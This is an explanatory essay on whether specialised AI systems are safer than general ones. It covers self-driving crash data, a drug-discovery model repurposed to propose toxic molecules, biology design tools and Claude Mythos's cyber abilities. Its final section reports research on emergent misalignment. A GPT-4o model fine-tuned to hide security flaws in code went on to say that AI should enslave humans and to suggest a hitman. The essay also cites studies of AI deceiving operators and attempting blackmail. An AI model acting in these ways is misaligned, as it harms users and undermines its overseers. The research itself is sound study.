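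The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, checked Waymo's safety record separately. Its researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents from the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, then judged which of the remaining crashes a person would have reported to the police. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. The crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

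These numbers apply to ordinary streets in a few American cities with little snow. Waymo's cars have driven too few miles for the comparison to include motorways or a separate result for deaths. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The study compares a narrow system with people, and nobody has put a general model in charge of a similar fleet. The record therefore shows that a narrow system can be safe, but not whether a general one would do worse.

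### Five reasons to expect specialised models to be safer

People who prefer specialised models usually give one or more of five reasons. The models can produce only a limited range of outputs. They lack the knowledge of people and computers needed to plan a deception. Their task is defined well enough for engineers to measure how often they fail. Anyone who misuses them can do harm in only one field. Finally, a person usually decides whether to act on their output. Each reason is stronger for some systems than for others among AlphaFold, the hurricane model and Waymo.

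A specialised system's short list of outputs limits the kinds of harm it can do much more than the amount. AlphaFold produces atomic positions and confidence scores, and the hurricane model produces weather forecasts. Neither can send an email or move money. Waymo's driving software can only steer, brake, accelerate and signal, but it controls a heavy vehicle among pedestrians. A hurricane forecast could lead to many deaths if it put the storm in the wrong place and officials relied on it.

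To mislead its operators, a system needs some grasp of what they believe and how they check its work. AlphaFold learned from proteins and the hurricane model from the atmosphere, so neither had an obvious way to acquire this knowledge. Waymo's case is less clear because a car has to predict what pedestrians and other drivers will do, but knowing how people move is very different from knowing what an engineer will look for in a safety test. Narrow training can still produce deception in some fields. A poker program learns to bluff because bluffing wins hands, even though it knows nothing about people outside the game.

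This is the best of the five reasons when the worry is loss of control. It does nothing to prevent accidents.

Evaluators can measure how often a specialised system fails, which helps anyone who has to decide whether to approve it. CASP can test AlphaFold on proteins it has never seen, meteorologists can compare forecasts with the storms that followed, and Waymo can count crashes per mile. Nobody can do the same for a chatbot without first deciding which of its many uses to include and how much each one matters.

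But a failure rate applies only to conditions like those of the test. An early AI weather model, FourCastNet, tended to become unstable when it forecast too far ahead, with errors that usually started at the poles and spread towards the equator. Its developers had to redesign it to handle the geometry of a sphere. A future hurricane could behave unlike any of the 5,000 in the training records. Waymo's figures have a further complication because they combine results from many versions of its software. The company relies on separate tests to decide whether a new version is ready for the road.

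Misuse of a specialised model is confined to its field, but how much that protects people depends on the field. It is hard to think of much harm anyone could do with a better hurricane forecast, and Google DeepMind has made its hurricane model free to download. AlphaFold's field is riskier, because knowing how molecules attach to proteins helps people design medicines, and some of the same knowledge could help them design poisons. Someone who took control of Waymo's fleet could do a great deal of damage through driving alone.

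A chemist who uses AlphaFold still has to make the molecule and test it, and the National Hurricane Center's forecasters decide what warning to issue. Waymo's cars lack this human safeguard, though they have the best-documented safety record of the three systems. A car can contact a remote worker for more information in unusual situations, but it does not wait for anyone to approve its ordinary decisions.

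Human supervision can even add a danger. Partly automated cars require a driver to stay alert and ready to take over, but IIHS points out that watching a machine is monotonous, attention drifts, and many drivers trust the technology too much. A forecaster who has seen the hurricane model get fifty storms right might also question it less on the fifty-first. This safeguard also has little to do with narrowness, since people can require human approval for a general model's actions too.

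### Marcus's argument and its limits

Marcus bases his case on how general models have behaved in tests. He notes that the industry cannot guarantee that its models will follow their safety instructions. In the passage quoted in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, he mentions studies in which AI deceived its operators, tried blackmail when its survival was threatened, and gave responses that could have led to murder. He argues that AlphaFold and Waymo's software "won't misbehave that way" because "their operating parameters are much narrower".

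He is almost certainly right about those particular kinds of misbehaviour. Blackmail requires knowing a secret, understanding why someone would want to keep it and being able to send a threat, and AlphaFold can do none of these. His argument combines the first two of the five reasons, and both are most convincing here.

It is a much weaker argument for safety in general, as Marcus's own earlier writing shows. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, he complains that driverless cars have trouble with "edge cases", unusual situations that confuse systems trained on ordinary ones, and that complicated domains produce more of them. For example, Semafor reported that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles in May 2025 after repeated collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Such a collision could injure a passenger even though the car has no intent to harm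 anyone.

Marcus's two positions are compatible, since a system can be incapable of blackmail and still crash. But the crash data suggest that edge cases matter less than he expected, at least in the cities where Waymo operates. The cars sometimes fail in strange situations, but people fail so often in ordinary ones, through speeding, drink or inattention, that the cars have a much better safety record.

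Edge cases also push developers to make narrow systems more general. Chains across driveways are rare in driving data, but training data drawn from a large share of the internet includes many pictures of chains and text explaining what they are for. In 2024, Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general-purpose model, Gemini. A car that ran on such a model could still only steer, brake, accelerate and signal, but it would now have knowledge of people. The miles driven by earlier software would also be a poor guide to how it might fail.

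Marcus's advice to stop using general models for everything may therefore be harder to follow than it sounds. A buyer can see that a product does only one job, but not what kind of model it uses. General models have also overtaken specialised ones in some fields, including mathematics, which gives developers another reason to use general models.

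## A toxic-molecule generator and other dangerous specialised models

A program that warns chemists when a new drug might poison patients has to model what makes molecules poisonous. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for medicines, found out how easily people could use such a program to design poisonous molecules instead. Since then, developers have built specialised models that can design proteins and even whole genomes, mostly without adding safeguards.

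### The 2022 study

The organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference asked the company to speak about how people might misuse AI in drug discovery. Its researchers, who had worked on improving health for decades, admitted that "the thought had never previously struck us". To prepare for the talk, they made software that normally avoids toxic molecules search for them instead, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be toxic (Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022)). The list included a known nerve agent, and some of the new molecules appeared to be even more toxic. Fabio Urbina, who worked at the company, and three co-authors described the exercise in *Nature Machine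 Intelligence*.

The software was clearly narrow. It had no goal of its own and couldn't plan or act in the world, so this was purely misuse, or at least a trial of it. Making the program more specialised would not have removed the danger, because the helpful and harmful versions relied on the same knowledge.

But nobody made any of the molecules, and a prediction of toxicity can be wrong. If only one prediction in a hundred were correct, the list would contain 400 real poisons and 39,600 false positives, and nobody could tell them apart without laboratory work. Even with a correct prediction, someone would still have to make the substance and turn it into a weapon.

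In a sceptical reply, *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents. This is a fair objection to the more alarmed readings of the study, because someone who wants a chemical weapon can try to make a known one, and is more likely to lack skill and materials than ideas. The researchers answered that many companies will make molecules to order, with few checks on what customers ask for. If so, a chemical weapon is easier to make than it seems, though that would also be true for someone who had never used AI.

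The researchers recommended that developers keep such models on their own servers and let others use them through a controlled connection, which would make misuse easier to notice and stop. They also proposed a hotline to the authorities and better ethical training for science students, especially those studying computing.

### Models that design proteins and genomes

AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. Design models work in the other direction, proposing new proteins that should have a certain shape or attach to a certain target. The University of Washington released a leading design model, RFdiffusion3, in December 2025 for anyone to download. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works to reduce biological dangers, reports that RFdiffusion3 does work that previously took several specialised models and runs about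 ten times faster than its predecessor. In early 2026, researchers using this family of models reported designing proteins that attach to their targets about as tightly as antibodies used as medicines.

Genome models learn from DNA much as language models learn from text. Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model from the Arc Institute, can predict the effects of genetic changes and help design new sequences. In 2025, researchers used a genome model to generate a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. This was the first time that generative AI had designed something on the scale of a whole genome.

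The models' designs often fail when scientists test them, and the experts NTI interviewed saw steady refinement rather than a fundamental change. The models still struggle with cases that differ much from their training data. In one comparison from November 2025, tools built for a single task beat large, broadly trained DNA models at predicting how active a gene would be. So in parts of biology, narrower tools are still more capable than broader ones.

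Rules that single out powerful general models would miss nearly all of these specialised models. The reported training compute of biology models ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. The top of that range is a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP limit that PauseAI and the EU share. The largest biology model in the survey has 100 billion parameters, also a tenth of PauseAI's parameter limit. Lowering the limits might not help much, because data seems to constrain biology models more than compute does.

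### How many have safeguards

In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biology models had any safeguard, such as a filter on harmful outputs, a restriction on who can use the model, or the removal of dangerous material from its training data. The most capable models, such as AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards.

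Epoch AI later surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards for 3.2% of them. The survey included leading general-purpose language models, because people also use them for biology, and 95% of those (about 21 of 22) had documented safeguards. Among the remaining 1,174 models, the share was 1.4% (about 17).

The comparison makes developers of specialised models look more reckless than they are. Many of the 1,174 models could do little harm and may not need safeguards. Language models extracted most of the data from published papers, which may not mention every precaution. A count of safeguards also doesn't show whether they work. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, for example, other people can sometimes undo the protection by training the model further.

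RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier study in which RAND, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated the dangers of 57 of the most advanced biological tools. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they needed individual follow-up. About half of the tools were in neither group, but eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source, so their developers could not withdraw them.

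One reason is that universities produce most published biology models, and academics normally share their code and data. Sharing lets other scientists check the work and build on it, but it also gives up the control that the 2022 researchers recommended.

### Dangerous systems short of AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues, who scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 against an educated adult, also list seven kinds of "strategically relevant" AI. They say some could arrive before AGI and others after it.

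| Type | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence |
| AGI | Match the mental abilities of a well-educated adult |
| Recursive AI | Do all the research needed to create much better AI, without people |
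| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed humans in virtually all cognitive domains |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people |

Pandemic AI and Cyberwarfare AI sound like specialised models, but their definitions require more than one skill. Pandemic AI has to both design and produce a pathogen, which no genome model can do alone. Cyberwarfare AI has to carry out a multi-stage campaign, so it needs to plan and to operate other software. Hendrycks and colleagues define both by the harm they could do, and building a fairly general system might be the easiest way to get either.

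Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first risks to society as a whole will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. AI's abilities have been uneven so far, and matching humans at everything is much harder than being dangerous at one thing. An expert who wanted to make a biological weapon would benefit from a model that was good at biology, even if it was bad at unrelated tasks.

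This is a convincing reason to worry about AI before AGI arrives. It is a weaker argument against specialised models, because a general model with one dangerous skill would fit the prediction just as well as a specialised biology tool. The article's examples of harm already under way are translators' loss of work and the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is a general model.

### Who can misuse them

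Specialised biology tools are hard to use. Users often need to know which tool suits the task, how to prepare the data and how to interpret the results, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. A general model can help with all of this in ordinary language, and an agent can increasingly operate the tools itself.

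Biosecurity experts distinguish between making harm easier to cause and increasing how much harm is possible. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that some participants at an expert meeting emphasised general models, which make knowledge and problem-solving available to more people. Others focused on specialised design tools, which may extend what a sophisticated group can do.

The two effects can multiply. Suppose 1,000 people have the skill to cause a certain amount of harm, and each is equally likely to try. A specialised tool that doubled the harm each person could do would double the expected total. So would a general assistant that gave another 1,000 people the same skill. If the assistant also taught everyone to use the tool, twice as many people could each do twice as much harm, and the expected total would quadruple.

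The evidence that general models help beginners is mixed. NTI describes three studies. A randomised trial found no statistically significant benefit for novices doing hands-on laboratory work, as of mid-2025. In another study, people with a language model completed more laboratory tasks, but the study was too small to be conclusive. The third found substantial benefits for biology done on a computer. Practical laboratory skill was therefore still an obstacle, at least with the models of 2025. The clearest gains were in computer work, where people also use specialised design tools.

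Adding safeguards to every specialised tool would solve only part of the problem. The Frontier Model Forum warns that general agents may get around a tool's protections, or use published research to reproduce some of what a restricted tool does. It recommends protecting the agent, the tool and the systems that connect them. The forum represents companies that build general models, which gives some weight to its acceptance that those models add to the danger.

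Some products combine specialised knowledge with a chatbot's ease of use. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to approved organisations only. It can connect to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. A model like this covers a single field, but it can explain its output in plain language, so using it takes much less expertise than using a genome model.

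Other protections work regardless of the kind of model a person has used. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises a RAND report with nine measures, including protecting biological tools and datasets and making weapon materials harder to obtain. A bill introduced in the US Senate in February 2026 would require companies that make DNA to screen orders and verify their customers' identities. These checks would apply when someone tries to turn a design into a physical object, a step the 2022 researchers never took.

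### Claude Mythos Preview

In cybersecurity, the most prominent example of a dangerous skill came from a general model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software.

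Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and calls its strength in cybersecurity "a direct result of that broader capability". A model that can understand and change complicated software can also find the mistakes in it. This is a problem for efforts to make general models safe by leaving out dangerous skills, because the dangerous skill here came with one that customers wanted.

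Outsiders disputed how large the advance was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. Sceptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. Independent researchers also tried eight open models on one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and all eight identified it. If several general models had similar skills, that strengthens the point that such skills can come with general ability.

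Restricting access also gave imperfect protection. NTI cites reports that unauthorised people were using the model within days of the announcement. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but had filters that passed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. This limited what the public could do, but the underlying model was still general, so its safety depended on the filters working.

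The filters covered three fields because Mythos 5 posed a danger in all three. Anthropic judged that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but found this much harder to judge than for earlier models. The 2022 drug-discovery program could not help a hacker, and its developers needed to worry about misuse in only one field. That is an advantage of specialised models only if developers think about misuse, and this program's developers hadn't done so until the conference invited them to speak about it.

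### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Narrowness gives the best protection against loss of control. Even when the drug-discovery program's developers told it to look for poisons, it only produced a list. It could not make the molecules or resist correction. Transformer accepts that loss of control depends on AGI, although the "Self-Sustaining AI" on Hendrycks and colleagues' list suggests that a less capable system might be enough. Such a system would still have to acquire resources and defend itself against people, which is far beyond a program that only designs molecules.

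Restricting a model to one field does little to prevent misuse if the field is pathogen design and the user is already an expert. Non-experts struggle to use specialised tools, but that barrier to misuse weakens as general agents learn to operate the tools.

Specialising a model does little to prevent accidents here either. If a drug-discovery model wrongly predicts that a molecule is harmless, patients depend on laboratory tests and clinical trials to catch the error, just as they would if a general model had proposed the drug.

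## Mathematics, where general models overtook specialised ones

Choosing specialised AI for safety sacrifices no capability in fields where it is also the best AI available, such as hurricane forecasting. This was true of mathematics in 2024. General-purpose models have since won gold at the Olympiad, settled hundreds of open problems and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so insisting on a specialised system in mathematics could now mean giving up much of the capability available.

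### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 of the 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 worked on geometry, and AlphaProof solved problems in algebra and number theory. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It learned by attempting a huge number of problems, using Lean to check each attempt. OpenAI had earlier trained models to find Lean proofs for problems from textbooks and American school contests.

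General models were well behind at that stage. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) describes the first AlphaGeometry as working at Olympiad level and GPT-4 as matching an undergraduate only in some cases. But the specialised systems already depended on general ones. DeepMind used its general model, Gemini, to translate practice problems from English into Lean, though people translated the contest problems by hand. Some of the solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

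At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Both read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the students' time limit. OpenAI described its entry as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not built for the Olympiad. Google's entry was also a general model, but Google had given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems.

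The general models' lead was still small, since the difference between 28 and 35 is one problem and the two scores come from different years' papers. Other general models of 2025 were weaker. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* found that xAI's Grok 4 was close to the best available at proof problems from hard school contests but had much room to improve on harder proofs.

### From contests to open problems

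The first well-known open problem to fall was about points on a plane. Place *n* points anywhere, and ask how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart. A row gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2*n*. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*),

where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n* itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. That looks tiny, but because it doesn't shrink, the new arrangements eventually beat Erdős's grid whatever the value of *C*.

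OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September. It shows that the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down in a finite time (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). OpenAI used 10,000 agents, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'*, 2026). OpenAI says the agents arrived at the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce a Lean version (quoted in Willison, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026).

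On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The method was much simpler this time, with most results coming from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent (2026), *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that it described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. That rate is low, but mathematicians had failed to solve these problems.

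OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and others needed repairs. None of the three had come with Lean code. About 45% of the 722 had, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and had a Lean version of the proof a day later.

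One of the October results concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies a limit of roughly *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10^16, the October result limits the error to about 10^14, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10^8.

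Six weeks later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Unlike the October work, which used single prompts, this was a collaboration between an expert and a model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the analogous situation in the real problem. He says Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps and "far outpaced" him near the end.

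Almost nobody expected an AI-assisted proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Then, on 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

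### How general were these models?

The evidence is strongest for the unit distance problem. OpenAI said it used a general-purpose model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes a language model trained for general reasoning.

Less is known about the model behind the October papers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls it an "internal frontier model" and links to the Navier–Stokes announcement, but doesn't explain how the company trained it. OpenAI wants to release it and to keep testing such models on other sciences, which suggests a broad model, though the company could still have trained it far more on mathematics than on anything else. Claude is a general-purpose model too, but Alpöge's expertise makes it hard to say how much of the Riemann proof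 to credit to the model alone.

Even a fully general model can succeed at mathematics for reasons other than its breadth. Developers train general models heavily on mathematics because answers are easy to check, and they spend far more on these models than on most specialised systems. A fair test would compare a general model with a mathematics-only model trained with the same compute, but none of these results does. The best mathematical AI is now general, or at least appears to be, but these results don't show that generality was necessary.

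Some companies still build specialised AI for mathematics. One of them, Axiom, recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. People had already proved it on paper, so Axiom's work formalised a known result.

### Why breadth might help

A general model can read a problem as a mathematician would write it. AlphaProof could not start until somebody had translated the problem into Lean, which takes skill and is easy to get wrong. Most mathematics also exists only in prose, so a system that learns from formal proofs alone has far less to learn from. That is why DeepMind had Gemini translate so many practice problems into Lean.

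Skills from one area can help in another, too. Lean proofs are computer code, so programming skill helps a model write them. In the unit distance proof, the model applied ideas from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary integers, to a question about points and distances. Erdős's construction already used one such system, the Gaussian integers. The model replaced it with more complicated systems whose symmetries create many more pairs at distance one. Number theorists knew these tools well but had not expected them to be useful for this problem.

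This kind of example, which people often have in mind when they argue for general AI, supports only part of their argument. Number theory and geometry are both mathematics, so a model trained only on mathematics, but on all of it, might have made the same connection without knowing anything about people, computer networks or biology. The other advantages need more breadth, because reading problems as posed requires a good command of language and writing Lean requires programming. But neither obviously requires knowing how to persuade someone or grow a virus.

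### Lean, the narrow checker

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel, which isn't AI, uses fixed rules to check whether each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. It applies the same rules whether a professor or a chatbot wrote the proof. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

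Checking proofs in Lean solves a practical problem that AI has made much worse. Mathematicians can't check every result they build on, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust (Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026)). Neither helps them judge 722 manuscripts written by a machine. A general model can be wrong in thousands of attempts, for any reason, and readers need only the one that passes Lean's check.

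General models have taken over writing formal proofs, which was once AlphaProof's speciality. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers. Lean, a specialised program, still checks the proofs, and so far there is no reason to change that.

But a proof that Lean accepts may prove the wrong statement. Xena gives a short definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, and 0^3 + 0^3 equals 0^3, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, but not the statement itself. An error that made a hard theorem trivially true would be more dangerous, because a valid proof could then exist.

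For around 38 of the roughly 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered more, but someone who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily have thought it did.

The Riemann proof shows what a thorough check involves. It runs to 17 million lines, far more than anyone can read, but the statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof after dozens of people had compiled it and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers also accepted it. Two of them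 have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. This matters because a bug had recently been found in Lean's logic. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker took less than half an hour.

Lean protects people only from false theorems. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. The Riemann checkers worked on an inert export for the same reason. A checker like this makes one kind of output trustworthy, but the model remains as open to misuse and as capable of deception as before.

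### Finance and medicine

General models overtook some specialised ones in other fields as early as 2023. Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model, on about half financial documents and half general text. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with GPT-4 on published tests. GPT-4 did better on most of them, scoring 76% to BloombergGPT's 43% on questions that required calculations from company reports. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and companies, but a small model trained for that task alone beat both by a wide margin.

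Google's Med-PaLM 2, then the leading specialised model in medicine, scored 86.5% on a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got GPT-4 to score 90.2% without medical fine-tuning. They showed it similar questions with worked answers, had it reason step by step, and used its most common answer over several attempts with the answer options shuffled. In 2024, the group reported that OpenAI's o1-preview did even better with an ordinary prompt.

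These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because they are between language models. BloombergGPT was probably much smaller than GPT-4, and Med-PaLM 2 was a general model with medical fine-tuning. The comparisons suggest that a bigger or better general model can make up for a lack of specialised training on tasks that consist of reading and answering questions. Exam scores are also weak evidence of how safely a model would treat patients.

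### The price of refusing general models

In 2024, a mathematician who used only specialised AI lost nothing by doing so at the Olympiad. A year later, the same choice meant losing about one problem in six. By the end of 2026, it meant losing most of the results above, though this is an upper estimate, because laboratories might have built much stronger specialised systems if they had put less into general ones.

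General models are also cheap to use, even on problems that may have occupied mathematicians for decades. Leech and colleagues put the compute for each October result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. That estimate probably leaves out failed attempts. If it does, and all 4,000 attempts cost the same, each of the 372 results cost about eleven times as much, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000, not counting the cost of training the model.

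It is harder to judge what the world would lose by waiting. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the October result on the zeta function, despite its importance to mathematics. Waiting ten more years for it would disappoint number theorists but harm nobody, whereas a ten-year delay to a drug could lead to deaths. Caution can therefore delay many theorems while doing little harm to human welfare.

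Mathematics also allows a compromise that many fields don't. A laboratory could keep a general model isolated and accept only proofs that pass an independent checker. It would get most of the benefit, and the model would have few ways to affect anything else. The model's abilities would still be just as broad, so this approach depends on the isolation working.

There are good reasons to doubt that general models will overtake AlphaFold or the hurricane model in the same way. Developers can train a model on as many new mathematics problems as they can generate, and Lean can check every attempt. Data on protein structures come from slow laboratory work, and there are records of only about 5,000 storms. Text is also much less useful in these fields. A great deal of mathematics is written down in books and papers, but the detailed state of the atmosphere is recorded in measurements, which a specialised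 model can use directly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Predictions about proteins and storms can also be tested, though slowly, so on his view general models may overtake specialised models there too, only later. Williams raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. For now, people who want a hurricane forecast or the shape of a protein can still choose a specialised model without giving up accuracy.

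## The insecure-code experiment: training a general model on one task does not make it narrow

To make a specialised AI model for a field such as law or medicine, developers usually fine-tune a general model on a particular task (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, *On the creation of narrow AI*, 2025). Google made Med-PaLM 2 this way. Fine-tuning can make a model better at its task, but the safety arguments for systems like AlphaFold apply to the resulting model only if fine-tuning also confines it to that task, and experiments since 2025 suggest that it doesn't.

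### Six thousand pieces of bad code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short coding tasks. In each, a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. For example, one function copies a file as requested but also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, whereas the original GPT-4o rarely did so.

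The model also changed in ways unrelated to code. When a user asked for three philosophical thoughts about AI, it replied that AI should enslave humans. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developers never intended. The original model gave none. With the same training, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025 and called it "emergent misalignment".

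GPT-4o itself graded the answers for harm, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. The researchers also chose the questions, so 20% is not the rate users would see in ordinary conversation.

Control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become hostile, so fine-tuning on code alone is not enough. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad change. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so their training had done something other than weaken their refusals.

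In the third and most informative control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. The broad misalignment did not appear even though the code was the same, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters. An assistant that supplies a flaw on request is helping the user rather than working against them by hiding a flaw in their program.

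### A villain already in the model

The leading explanation is that during pre-training, a model learns from a huge amount of human writing to predict the words of many kinds of people and characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on hidden sabotage could then strengthen whatever the model uses to represent malicious characters in general, which would also affect its answers about husbands and philosophy. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found evidence for this when they identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside the model that grew stronger with such training.

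*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on four open models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought them almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The experiments show that such features can cause emergent misalignment, but not that every case arises this way. Other researchers attribute emergent misalignment to the training process itself.

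The effect doesn't depend on the later training that turns a model into a polite assistant. Betley and colleagues also found it in the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which had not had that training. Alibaba built Qwen2.5-Coder for programming, but the chat version could also answer questions about dinner parties and ruling the world, so specialising in code had not limited it to code.

### How robust is the effect?

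Later work has reproduced emergent misalignment many times but found it very uneven. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. For each behaviour, they calculated

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

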